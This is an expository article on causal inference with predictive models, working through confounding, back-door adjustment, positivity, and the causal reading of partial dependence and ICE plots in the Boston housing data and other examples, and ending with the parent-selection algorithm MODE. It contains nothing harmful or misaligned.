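# When a Predictive Model Can Be Used to Estimate Causal Effects

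## What a predictive model learns and what a causal effect is

A predictive model is a function that takes the known characteristics of a case and returns an estimate of something not yet known about it. The unknown quantity is the outcome, written Y, and the characteristics are the features, written X. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. A firm that knows which customers are likely to leave may also want to know what would make them stay. This is a question about a causal effect, which is the change in the outcome that would follow if someone altered a feature in the world. The firm could change one input, run the model again and take the difference between the two predictions, but that difference usually does not equal the causal effect. Whether it does depends on which features the model has and how the data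 arose. The two are equal mainly when the features include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects.

### Observing a value and setting it

Supervised learning, the usual way of building a predictive model, fits a function to past cases whose outcomes are known and tries to keep the errors small on new cases of the same kind. What the best possible function is depends on how one counts errors. For squared errors, as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains, it is the conditional mean,

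E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome among all cases whose features happen to equal x. If the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 and 0, this average is the probability of a yes. Other ways of counting errors lead to other summaries, such as the most likely category, but *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) shows that the standard ones all derive from the distribution of Y given X in the population that supplied the data. More data or a better algorithm brings a model closer to that distribution, and to nothing else.

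A causal effect concerns a different quantity,

E[Y | do(X = x)],

the average outcome if someone set X to x for everybody. The do( ) marks a value that someone imposes, as opposed to one that an observer finds. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, illustrate the gap with an old example: European regions with more storks have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well, and a government that imported storks on its advice would be disappointed.

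The stork example is easy because nobody believes that storks bring babies. It is harder to judge whether a shop's coupons increase sales. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers, half of them loyal, and sends a coupon to 80% of the loyal customers and 20% of the others. Suppose also that 70% of the loyal customers and 30% of the others buy something, whether or not they receive a coupon.

| | Customers with a coupon | Of whom buy | Customers without | Of whom buy |
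|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| Other | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

A model with the coupon as its only feature will predict 0.62 for customers who have one and 0.38 for those who do not. Both predictions are correct. But the share of buyers would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 whether the shop sent a coupon to everyone or to no one, so the coupon has no effect. The difference of 0.24 between the predictions comes entirely from loyalty. 80% of coupon holders are loyal, compared with 20% of other customers, a gap of 0.6. Loyal customers' probability of buying is 0.4 higher, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

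If loyalty is added to the features, the model will predict 0.7 for loyal customers and 0.3 for the others, with or without a coupon. The coupon then makes zero difference to the prediction in both groups. Adding this one column corrects the estimate of the coupon's effect, with the same customers and the same algorithm. Other columns can make such an estimate worse, and identifying them requires a way of writing down what causes what.

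### Causal graphs

The standard notation is a graph, in a framework due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, represents each variable by a point and draws an arrow from a cause to its effect. A variable with an arrow straight into Y is a direct cause, or parent, of Y. Anything that one can reach from Y by following arrows forwards is a descendant of Y. An arrow only allows for an effect, whose size the data must settle, whereas a missing arrow asserts that there is none, so the assumptions of a graph lie in the arrows that its author leaves out. The graph for the shop is

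coupon ← loyalty → purchase,

with no arrow from coupon to purchase.

Each graph represents a set of equations, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its parents and from background factors outside the graph. To represent do(X = x), Pearl replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into X from the graph. In the shop example, it means dropping the mailing rule and sending everyone a coupon. Loyalty then no longer affects who has a coupon, so the association that the rule produced between coupons and purchases disappears.

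Loyalty is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment (the feature whose effect we want to estimate) and the outcome. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. If coupons bring people to the shop's website and some of the visitors buy, the visit is a mediator (coupon → visit → purchase).

The collider, a variable that two arrows point to, is the least intuitive of these structures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, give the example of wine, whose price depends on both its quality and the market where it is sold (quality → price ← market). Quality and market may be unrelated, but among bottles at the same price, those from the more expensive market will tend to be worse. Comparing only bottles at the same price therefore creates an association between quality and market that was not there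 before. Pearl makes the same point with two independent coin tosses. Someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees that one landed heads, can infer that the other landed tails.

If a model predicts quality from price, price is an effect of the outcome. Such features often predict the outcome very well, but changing them does not change the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example in which hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can use a regression to estimate the hours from the grade, but adding a few points to the grade will not change how long the student studied.

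### Four kinds of effect

For a treatment with two values, 1 and 0, the average effect is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

the mean difference over the whole population. The conditional average effect is the same difference among units with given values w of some other features W:

E[Y | do(X = 1), W = w] − E[Y | do(X = 0), W = w].

Li and colleagues note that W should usually contain no descendants of the treatment or the outcome. Conditional effects matter when a treatment helps some people more than others, and the features that predict who benefits may differ from those that predict the outcome. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, reanalysed a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked thirteenth among the features for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but second for explaining how the estimated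 effect of the bonus varied.

Average and conditional effects differ in whose outcomes they average. A separate choice is which causal routes to count. The total effect of moving the treatment from x to x′ lets everything downstream respond:

E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)].

With values 1 and 0 this is the average effect again, under a name that stresses the routes. The controlled direct effect holds the mediators Z at chosen values z while the treatment changes:

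E[Y | do(X = x′), do(Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)].

Li and colleagues extend the definition so that Z covers all the other features, mediators or not.

Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its direct effect may be harmful while its total effect is less harmful or even protective. A doctor interested in the biology wants the direct effect, which does not depend on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, while someone counting cases of thrombosis in a population wants the total effect.

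The choice of features determines whether a predictive model estimates the total effect or a direct effect, often without anyone having made that decision deliberately. Imagine a second shop that mails its coupons at random. A coupon raises the chance of a visit to the website from 30% to 60%. Visitors buy with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.1, with or without a coupon, and nothing else affects both visits and purchases. The total effect of the coupon is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) − (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. A model that leaves out the visit will show this effect, while a model that includes it will show zero. Zero is the correct controlled direct effect, but it would badly mislead a manager deciding whether to print more coupons.

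Changing a model's inputs one at a time can therefore produce different kinds of effects. Li and colleagues consider a graph in which one feature affects both the outcome and a second feature, which also affects the outcome. Changing the second feature while holding the first fixed corresponds to a conditional average effect, because the first is a confounder. Changing the first while holding the second fixed corresponds to a controlled direct effect, because the second is a mediator.

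### The back-door criterion and positivity

Adding loyalty to the shop's model worked because loyalty was the only source of confounding. Pearl's back-door criterion generalises this. A back-door path is any chain of arrows between the treatment X and the outcome Y, in whatever directions the arrows point, that has an arrow into X at the treatment's end. A set of variables S meets the criterion if

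1. no member of S is a descendant of X, and
2. S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

S blocks a path if the path runs through a member of S that is not a collider on it, or if it contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S. When S meets the criterion, observing and setting the treatment come to the same thing within each group that shares the values s:

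E[Y | do(X = x), S = s] = E[Y | X = x, S = s].

Averaging over the groups gives the adjustment formula,

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σₛ E[Y | X = x, S = s] P(S = s).

It helps to put this beside the ordinary conditional mean, which one can write as

E[Y | X = x] = Σₛ E[Y | X = x, S = s] P(S = s | X = x).

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the two groups. The conditional mean for coupon holders uses each group's share of coupon holders, 0.8 and 0.2, and gives 0.62. The adjustment formula uses each group's share of all customers, 0.5 and 0.5, and gives 0.5.

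The treatment's direct causes always meet the criterion, provided that the background factors behind the variables are independent. Otherwise, it is unsafe to adjust for whatever variables are available. For example, a confounder C with arrows into both X and Y may also be a collider on a longer path, X ← A → C ← B → Y. Adjusting for C alone closes the short path, X ← C → Y, but opens the longer one. Adjusting for C together with A or B closes both. Pearl therefore warns against the common practice of conditioning on every measurement taken before the treatment, since some of them can increase the bias.

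The back-door criterion is sufficient, but some valid adjustment sets fail it. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) credits Shpitser with a later criterion that also covers those sets. It also describes how, under further conditions, a mediator can be used to identify the effect when nobody has recorded the confounder. For reading effects off a predictive model, the back-door criterion is usually the relevant one.

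Adjustment has one more requirement. The formula uses the average outcome at each treatment value within each group, so every value must occur in every group:

P(X = x | S = s) > 0 for every x and every s that occurs.

This condition is called positivity, or overlap. If the shop had sent a coupon to every loyal customer, its records would not show how loyal customers behave without one. The predictive model would still return a prediction for a loyal customer without a coupon, but it would be extrapolated from other customers and would look like any other prediction. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that when positivity fails and nothing restricts the distributions involved, there are data sets from which no method can determine the average effect.

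### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Altering an input of a model does have an effect, and a perfectly real one, on the model's output. In the shop's first model, switching the coupon from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.24 every time. What it does to the customer is another matter. Georgiades and Varnava set the two targets side by side. Methods for explaining predictions account for

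f(x) − f_base,

the gap between the model's output for one case and a reference output such as the average. A causal explanation accounts for

E[Y | do(a₁), X = x] − E[Y | do(a₀), X = x],

the gap between the outcomes of two actions a₁ and a₀ for cases like this one (they write it in an equivalent notation). The model f does not appear in the causal expression at all.

Confusing what a predictive model learns with a causal effect has practical consequences in algorithmic recourse, which advises people how to reverse an automated decision against them. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid using a model whose features include symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the model's prediction and get in while still infected. König and colleagues call a change in the prediction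 "acceptance" and a change in the underlying condition "improvement", and they argue that advice should aim at improvement. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a credit example in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, where a borrower opens dummy card accounts, which raises the credit score without improving the ability to repay. Making the model rely less on such features is possible, but König and colleagues point out that it may reduce accuracy, because symptoms help predict infection. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore doesn't restrict the model's use of these features and restricts the advice instead.

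The same confusion arises over which features are "important". Zhao and Hastie list three meanings: how strongly a feature affects the model's output, how much it adds to predictive accuracy, and how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on it. Only the last is causal. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) showed in *FADO* how far these meanings can diverge. They generated data from five small causal graphs, fitted a model made of decision trees to each dataset, and measured the model's reliance on each feature with TreeSHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features.

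| Role of the feature | Model relies on it | Setting it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Yes | Yes |
| Mediator | Yes | Yes |
| Cause that acts only through that mediator | No | Yes |
| Shares a recorded common cause with the outcome | No | No |
| Descendant of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Collider: common effect of the outcome and another feature | Yes | No |

A manager who acted only on the features the model relies on would waste effort on those in the last two rows and overlook the cause in the third, which adds nothing to the prediction once the mediator is included. The fourth row describes the coupon in the model that includes loyalty. Without loyalty, the model would rely heavily on the coupon.

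### Identification and estimation

An effect estimated from a predictive model can be wrong because the data cannot determine it, or because the model failed to learn something the data contained. The first problem is a failure of identification. In Pearl's definition, a set of assumptions identifies an effect if the effect is the same in any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data.

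Suppose the shop never recorded loyalty. Its data would then show only that half the customers have coupons, and that 62% of those customers buy, compared with 38% of the rest. Another shop would have exactly the same data if it handed out coupons by tossing a coin and the coupons raised the purchase rate from 38% to 62%. The effect is zero in the first shop and 0.24 in the second, but we couldn't distinguish the shops from these data, even with a million more records from each. We could if we also had records of loyalty, or knew which shop had tossed a coin. Stith and colleagues stress that the assumption that the recorded features remove all confounding can't be tested with the data. It has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose.

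If an effect is identified, unlimited data would give the right answer, but a finite sample gives only an estimate. The simplest is the plug-in estimate, which is the difference between the fitted model's predictions when one input is changed. Its accuracy depends first on how much data there is for each comparison. If the shop sent coupons to 99% of its 500 loyal customers, positivity would hold, but only about 5 of them would be without a coupon. The standard error of their purchase rate would be about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the 100 without coupons in the original example. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) makes the general point that positivity is enough to identify an average effect but not to estimate it efficiently. Researchers therefore usually assume a stricter version, in which the probability of treatment stays at least a fixed distance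 from 0 and 1.

When a simple formula with a few unknown coefficients is correct, quadrupling the data halves the error. *Challenges in Obtaining Valid Causal Effect Estimates with Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that for flexible methods that assume no such formula, such as random forests, the error typically shrinks more slowly as data is added, and more slowly still when there are more features.

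A model trained to predict outcomes can also miss a causal effect, because leaving the effect out may barely increase the prediction error. Suppose that a coupon goes to a random half of customers and raises purchases from 49% to 51%. A model that ignores the coupon and predicts 50% for everyone is off by 0.01 from the purchase rate in each group, which adds only 0.0001 to a mean squared error of about 0.25. An algorithm that drops weak inputs to avoid fitting noise might well drop the coupon. The plug-in estimate of the coupon's effect would then be zero, when the true effect is two percentage points.

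Dedicated causal estimators aim to reduce errors of this sort, but they cannot correct for a feature that should not be in the data. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a real marketing experiment that e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited the website. They added a column equal to the outcome plus some noise. A predictive model ranked visitors above non-visitors almost perfectly, and TreeSHAP identified the added column as the model's most important feature. The researchers then ran the DR-Learner, a method designed for causal estimation, on each column in turn as if it were the treatment. It gave the added column an effect about thirty times as large as its next largest estimate, although changing that column could not have affected whether anyone visited the website. FADO, their own method for estimating causal effects, made the same mistake.

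## Boston house prices: when a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A plug-in estimate changes one input and compares the model's predictions. Analysts often do this for every case in the data over a range of values, then plot the average prediction as a curve. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced this curve, the partial dependence plot, in 2001 to show how predictions depend on a feature when a model is too complicated to read directly. In a 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2021, Zhao and Hastie pointed out that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula, so the curve shows a causal effect under the right assumptions. Guides still warn against reading the plot causally. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), for example, tells clinical researchers that it shows association and can mislead anyone who needs a causal answer. Zhao and Hastie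 tried the causal reading on data about air pollution and house prices in Boston.

### The plot and the adjustment formula

Let X be the feature on the horizontal axis, W all the other features together, and g the fitted model. The partial dependence of g on X is

PD(x) = Σ_w g(x, w) P(W = w),

with an integral in place of the sum if W is continuous. To estimate it from n cases, an analyst overwrites X with the value x in every case, leaves the other features as they were, and averages the predictions:

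(1/n) Σᵢ g(x, wᵢ).

Repeating this for many values of x traces the curve. The adjustment formula, with W as the adjustment set, is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_w E[Y | X = x, W = w] P(W = w).

Both formulas weight each combination w by its share of the whole population. The only difference is that the partial dependence formula averages the model's prediction g(x, w), while the back-door formula averages the true conditional mean. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates that mean. The curve therefore shows the average outcome under do(X = x) if g is close to the conditional mean (an estimation condition) and W, every feature except X, meets the back-door criterion (an identification condition).

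An average over only the cases that really have X = x would be a different quantity:

Σ_w g(x, w) P(W = w | X = x).

For the first coupon shop's model with loyalty included, partial dependence gives the correct 0.5 with or without a coupon, while this conditional average brings back the confounded 0.62 and 0.38. Friedman preferred partial dependence for a reason unrelated to causes. If g is the sum of a function of X and a function of W, partial dependence recovers the function of X, up to a constant. The conditional average does not recover it, because the mix of other features changes with x.

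*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”* (Zhao, 2024) lists two further assumptions. One is positivity, which may fail here because overwriting X in every case can produce combinations of features that never occur. The other is that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading needs a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram and check the back-door criterion, and a tool such as the partial dependence plot to display the result. Knowledge of the subject is the hardest of these to obtain. They note that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect the thinking it requires.

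### Air pollution in 506 areas

The Boston data come from *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air* (Harrison and Rubinfeld, 1978), which studied how much people would pay for cleaner air. The units are 506 census tracts in and around the city in 1970. The outcome is the median value of owner-occupied homes in a tract, and the treatment is the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The other features include the crime rate, the number of rooms, the age of the houses, the distance to centres of employment, the pupil-teacher ratio, and the racial and social composition of the residents.

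Harrison and Rubinfeld fitted a regression in which the logarithm of the house value falls by 0.0064 times the square of the nitrogen oxide concentration, measured in parts per hundred million. In that equation, the percentage loss from each extra part grows steadily, without any jump. A rise from 4 to 5 parts lowers values by about 6%, and a rise from 6 to 7 lowers them by about 8%. When all the variables are at their averages, one extra part lowers the median value by $1,613.

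Zhao and Hastie instead trained three flexible models that combine many decision trees, without imposing such a formula. A random forest averages trees grown on random resamples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) sums many small trees and also provides a measure of the sum's uncertainty. The partial dependence curves were roughly flat until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, where predicted prices dropped. The BART curve was also erratic between 0.6 and 0.7. Zhao and Hastie concluded that the curves did not support Harrison and Rubinfeld's assumption of a smooth relationship.

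To interpret the curves causally, Zhao and Hastie assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, and that the other features block every back-door path. They say in a footnote that these assumptions rest only on their "subjective judgment". They call the first "quite reasonable", since pollution is more likely to be an effect of the other features than a cause. Industry and highways do produce pollution, but dirty air may also drive away households that can afford to move, which would change an area's social composition, one of the features. The data cannot confirm the second assumption, and they leave open whether the drop at 0.67 is causal or comes from confounding that the features do not capture.

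There are good reasons to doubt the drop. All three models are made of trees, which predict in steps, so their agreement on a sharp fall is weaker evidence than agreement among different kinds of models would be. The pollution data are also coarse. Bivand (2017) explains in *Revisiting the Boston data set* that the values came from a simulation of traffic and industrial emissions, not from air measurements in each of the 506 tracts. The simulation produced values for 122 zones, 96 of them in the study area, and Harrison and Rubinfeld gave each tract the value of its zone. A cut at 0.67 therefore separates whole zones, most of which coincide with entire towns, and any other difference between the more polluted towns and the rest could produce the same drop.

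The data are thinnest in central Boston, where the air was worst. Some tracts there had no owner-occupied one-family houses, and others had median values outside the $5,000 to $50,000 range that the census form could record. Yet the right-hand end of the partial dependence curve is the average of predictions for all 506 tracts, including outer suburbs, as if they all had the city centre's air.

Bivand repeated the analysis with different units, using regressions much like the original one. The estimated value of reducing pollution by one part per hundred million was $1,254 with 489 tracts as the units and $2,118 with the 96 zones. It rose to $4,178 when he added the features of neighbouring zones and gave more weight to zones with more houses. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of units, which most users of the data never examined. These regressions cannot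 show whether the drop is real, because they assume a smooth relationship.

The housing market may also violate the assumption that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. If one suburb's air becomes cleaner, buyers may move there from a neighboring suburb, where prices then fall even though the air hasn't changed. In that case, comparing cleaner and dirtier areas would not show how prices would change if the air improved everywhere.

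### When another feature lies downstream

Partial dependence holds all the other features at their recorded values. If one of them is a mediator, the curve leaves out whatever part of the effect passes through it, as happened with website visits in the second coupon shop. If the mediator and the outcome also share an unrecorded cause, the curve may also show the wrong direct effect. Suppose some of that shop's customers are fans of the brand, who visit and buy more often. The mediator is now a collider (coupon → visit ← fan). Visitors without a coupon are more likely to be fans than visitors with one, so among visitors the coupon will seem to discourage buying.

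Zhao and Hastie show how much a mediator can matter by taking distance to the centres of employment as the treatment. In the raw data, houses farther out are worth more. They read this as the total effect, on the grounds that none of the other features determines where an area lies. But part of the effect passes through features such as crime, which tends to be higher near the centre. To separate the direct effect they used individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. An ICE plot draws the curve

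x ↦ g(x, wᵢ)

separately for each case i, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. If W contains mediators, and the other assumptions hold, each curve shows a controlled direct effect with the mediators at that case's values. The curves for distance slope downwards. Between two areas that are otherwise alike, people pay more for the one closer to work, although the difference is substantial only very near the centre.

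ICE curves also show whether an effect varies. The curves for pollution all drop when pollution is near 0.67 and have similar shapes, which suggests that pollution, or something it stands in for, lowers prices by about the same amount everywhere. When the curves are parallel like this, the direct effect is the same whatever values the mediators take.

A second dataset, on the fuel economy of 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, shows both situations. A car's country or region of origin affects its weight, engine and most other features, so a simple comparison by origin gives the total effect. Japanese cars get the most miles per gallon and American cars the fewest. But American engines are on average more than twice as large as the others. With engine size and the remaining features held fixed, the ICE curves still show an advantage for Japanese cars, but a much smaller one.

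Acceleration comes last in the causal order, because the other features determine it and none of them depends on it. Its partial dependence curve can therefore show its total effect on fuel economy. The two are strongly associated in the raw data, but the curves suggest that the effect is small, and its direction differs among the three algorithms. All three relied on the same causal assumptions, so the difference must come from estimation.

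Zhao and Hastie also studied 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable to estimate how the sentiment of a title affects the number of times readers share the article. Zhao and Hastie treated all the other features as possible confounders, because editors usually settle on the title near the end. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles had up to 30% more shares in the raw data, but the partial dependence curve showed an effect of at most 10%. A story's newsworthiness could influence both its title and its shares, so 10% may still be too high if the recorded features don't fully capture newsworthiness. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

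### Letting the other features respond

To estimate the total effect of a feature with mediators, an analyst could train a new model without the mediators, or keep the existing model and let the mediators change. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024) take the second approach in *Causal Dependence Plots* by adding a causal model of how the features affect one another. For each case, they set the treatment to a new value, use the causal model to work out how the features downstream would respond, and feed the altered case into the predictive model. A total dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of the treatment.

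They illustrate the method with invented data on parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Income is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, in arbitrary units, and

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

Both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2. Income raises salaries through school funding and lowers them directly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an average salary of 2p³ − p² under do(P = p), so raising income from 1 to 1.5 increases the average salary by 3.5. If funding is held fixed, only the −p² term changes, and the same increase in income lowers the average salary by 1.25. If a model had learned the salary equation exactly, its total dependence curve would rise over this range and its partial dependence curve would fall.

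The same reversal occurs in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of a signalling protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules, and took the causal graph from earlier research. As the level of the enzyme PKA increased, the total dependence curve rose while the partial dependence curve fell. The difference between the curves also matters when checking a model for discrimination, because a partial dependence plot for a protected characteristic can look flat even if the characteristic strongly affects the predictions through other features.

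Loftus and colleagues also proved that partial dependence can always be interpreted causally as a natural direct effect on the prediction. A natural direct effect, unlike a controlled direct effect, leaves the mediators at the values they would have had without the intervention, which may differ from case to case. The proof shows that both calculations give the model the same inputs. For a case with features (x, w), setting the treatment to x′ may change the features in w that are descendants of the treatment. To isolate the direct effect, a second intervention returns those features to their recorded values. The other features in w never changed, so the model's input is now (x′, w), which is also the input for the ICE curve at x′. The direct-effect curve and the ICE curve are therefore identical for every case, and so are their averages.

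This holds for any predictive model and any causal graph, because a model's output depends only on its inputs. For the same reason, the result concerns the prediction and not necessarily the outcome, as Loftus and colleagues stress. For it to apply to the outcome as well, the model must match the conditional mean, and no unrecorded variable may confound the outcome with the treatment or with a mediator.

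"Natural" also has a slightly different meaning here from the usual one. For a treatment with values 0 and 1, the standard definition keeps the mediators at the values they would have without the treatment. Zhao shows that, if nothing confounds the treatment and the mediators, this amounts to averaging over the untreated cases only:

E[g(1, W) − g(0, W) | X = 0].

The accumulated local effects plot, an alternative to the partial dependence plot, uses this formula. Partial dependence averages the same difference over everyone. Suppose the second shop gives coupons to half its customers, and a coupon now also raises website visitors' chance of buying from 0.5 to 0.7 but has no direct effect on anyone else. Without a coupon, 30% of customers visit the website, so the standard natural direct effect is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Across all customers, 45% visit, so the difference in partial dependence is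 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The two are equal if the direct effect is the same for everyone.

The salary data also show a weakness in the requirement that the model predict well. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest that fitted these data well, and its errors showed no trend with income or funding. Yet its partial dependence on income rose slightly, although the true direct effect is negative. This is probably because funding follows income so closely. Where income is 1, funding is near 2, and where income is 1.5, it is near 6.75. To draw the curve at 1.5, the forest has to predict salaries for children of rich parents in poorly funded schools, and the data contain practically none. Many different functions fit the observed cases about equally well but give different predictions for the missing ones. Accurate predictions on new data of the same kind cannot show which function is right, because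 those data lack the same combinations.

A total dependence plot avoids many of these unrealistic combinations because funding changes along with income, but it needs a correct account of how the treatment affects the other features. Loftus and colleagues tested how much this matters with data on breast tumours, using an algorithm to infer the causal graph. The algorithm linked uniformity of cell size to uniformity of cell shape but could not determine which affected the other. When they drew the total dependence plot for cell shape with the arrow in each direction and without an arrow, the apparent effect on the predicted diagnosis changed, although the predictive model was the same.

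## A model given every direct cause and nothing the outcome affects

Zhao and Hastie had to argue separately for each treatment that the other features met the back-door criterion. That is manageable when the treatment is air pollution or the wording of a title, but often nobody knows in advance which feature will be the treatment. Li and colleagues describe data on people's diets and habits, in which the outcome is whether they have a heart attack in their sixties. A person who wants to lower this risk has to compare the effects of changing each habit, so each feature in turn is the treatment and the others are the adjustment set.

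Whether the others are suitable depends on the causal graph among the features, which analysts rarely know and often cannot learn from the data. If X₁ and X₂ both affect Y and are associated with each other, either may affect the other, and both graphs can generate exactly the same data. But changing X₁ while holding X₂ fixed gives a conditional average effect if X₂ affects X₁, and a controlled direct effect if X₁ affects X₂.

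Li and colleagues observe that the number is the same either way. As long as X₁ and X₂ are the only direct causes of Y, both effects equal

P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1, X₂ = x₂) − P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 0, X₂ = x₂),

which contains no do( ) and which an ordinary predictive model estimates. The analyst can therefore do without the graph, and needs to know only that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects.

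### Five assumptions

The proofs are for features and outcomes coded 0 and 1, but they also hold for continuous variables when averages replace probabilities. The proofs rest on five assumptions.

1. Markov condition: given its parents, every variable is independent of all variables that are not its descendants.
2. Faithfulness: the data contain no independences except those that follow from the graph.
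3. Complete direct causes: the features include every direct cause of Y.
4. No descendants: the features include nothing that Y affects.
5. Consistent model: the training data are an unbiased sample of the population, and the model's probability of Y given its parents equals the population's.

The first two assumptions connect a graph to the data it generates, and most methods for learning graphs from data need them. The third and fourth are claims about the world that someone who knows the subject has to defend. The third allows some hidden variables. For example, an unrecorded taste for healthy living may lead people both to exercise and to eat vegetables. The assumption still holds if this taste affects the heart only through habits recorded in the data. If it also affects the heart another way, it is a hidden direct cause and the assumption fails. The complete direct causes assumption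 therefore includes the usual assumption that there are no unrecorded confounders.

A year earlier, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) used a similar theorem to explain a model's output in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*. The no-descendants assumption automatically holds in that setting, because a model's output cannot affect its inputs. When Y is the real outcome, the assumption is false in many data sets.

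### Why observing and setting coincide

The graph's equation for the outcome is Y = f(parents, U), where U stands for the background factors that affect only Y. Under the Markov condition, U is independent of the parents, so it has the same distribution among cases whose parents have the values p as it has overall. Setting the parents to p also leaves the distribution of U unchanged, because an intervention replaces only the equations for the parents. The outcome is therefore distributed as f(p, U) in both situations.

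Lemma 1 extends this to mixtures in which someone sets some of the parents and merely observes the others. If X₁ to Xₚ are all the parents of Y, then for any k up to p

P(y | do(x₁), …, do(xₖ), xₖ₊₁, …, xₚ) = P(y | x₁, …, xₚ).

To prove it, Li and colleagues remove the interventions one at a time, using one of Pearl's rules for exchanging interventions and observations. The rule lets them replace do(xₖ) with xₖ if Y's other parents block every path between Xₖ and Y that remains after deleting the arrows out of Xₖ. If such a path reaches Y through another parent, conditioning on that parent blocks it. If it goes through one of Y's effects instead, it must contain a collider that is a descendant of Y. No parent of Y is also its descendant, so conditioning on the parents does not unblock the path at that collider.

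When X₁ affects X₂, an adjustment set containing X₂ fails the back-door criterion for X₁, because X₂ is a descendant of the treatment. Lemma 1 avoids this problem because its formula gives the effect of X₁ with X₂ held fixed by intervention, rather than the total effect of X₁.

Data sets usually contain more features than the parents of Y. Lemma 2 covers an imaginary experiment in which someone sets every feature, and then changes only Xᵢ from 0 to 1. If Xᵢ is a parent of Y and Z is the set of the other parents, the controlled direct effect is

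P(y | Xᵢ = 1, Z = z) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, Z = z).

If Xᵢ is not a parent of Y, the effect is zero. A feature can influence Y only along a chain of arrows into Y, and the last variable before Y in every chain is a parent. When the experimenter holds the parents fixed, intervening on variables further back therefore does not change Y. Intervening on the effects of Y does not change it either, because Y does not depend on them. Only the intervention on the parents matters, and by Lemma 1 it can be replaced with an observation of the parents.

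Lemma 2 does not use the no-descendants assumption. An analyst who knows the parents can train a model on those columns alone, even if other columns are descendants of the outcome. The assumption is necessary when the analyst does not know which features are the parents and either searches for them or gives the model every feature.

### Finding the parents

According to Lemma 3, conditional independence tests can identify the parents if the tests make no statistical errors. A parent remains associated with Y whichever other features one conditions on. Any other feature becomes independent of Y once the conditioning set contains all the parents, if not before.

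In the first coupon shop, for example, coupons and purchases are not associated among equally loyal customers, so the coupon is not a parent of purchases. Loyalty is a parent, because loyal customers buy more whether or not they have a coupon.

Among features that aren't parents of Y, the Markov condition guarantees only that the non-descendants of Y drop out. An effect of Y can stay associated with Y in every test, just as a parent does. In the earlier example of hours of study and grades, if the hours were the outcome, the tests would identify the grade as a direct cause.

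Faithfulness ensures that feature selection keeps the parents of Y. Suppose that X₁ = 2·X₂ + noise and Y = −6·X₂ + 3·X₁ + noise. Raising X₂ by one unit lowers Y by 6 directly and raises it by 6 through X₁. The two effects cancel, so X₂ and Y are uncorrelated, and an algorithm that begins by discarding features unrelated to Y will discard X₂ despite its large direct effect. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but near-cancellation or a parent's weak effect has the same result in a modest sample.

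Li and colleagues combine the three lemmas in an algorithm they call MODE, which works as follows.

1. Search for the parents of Y with an existing algorithm such as PC-Select. These algorithms return the parents and the direct effects of Y together, so the user relies on the no-descendants assumption to treat them all as parents.
2. Delete every other feature.
3. Train any supervised learning model f on the remaining columns.
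4. Predict the outcome for the person in question.
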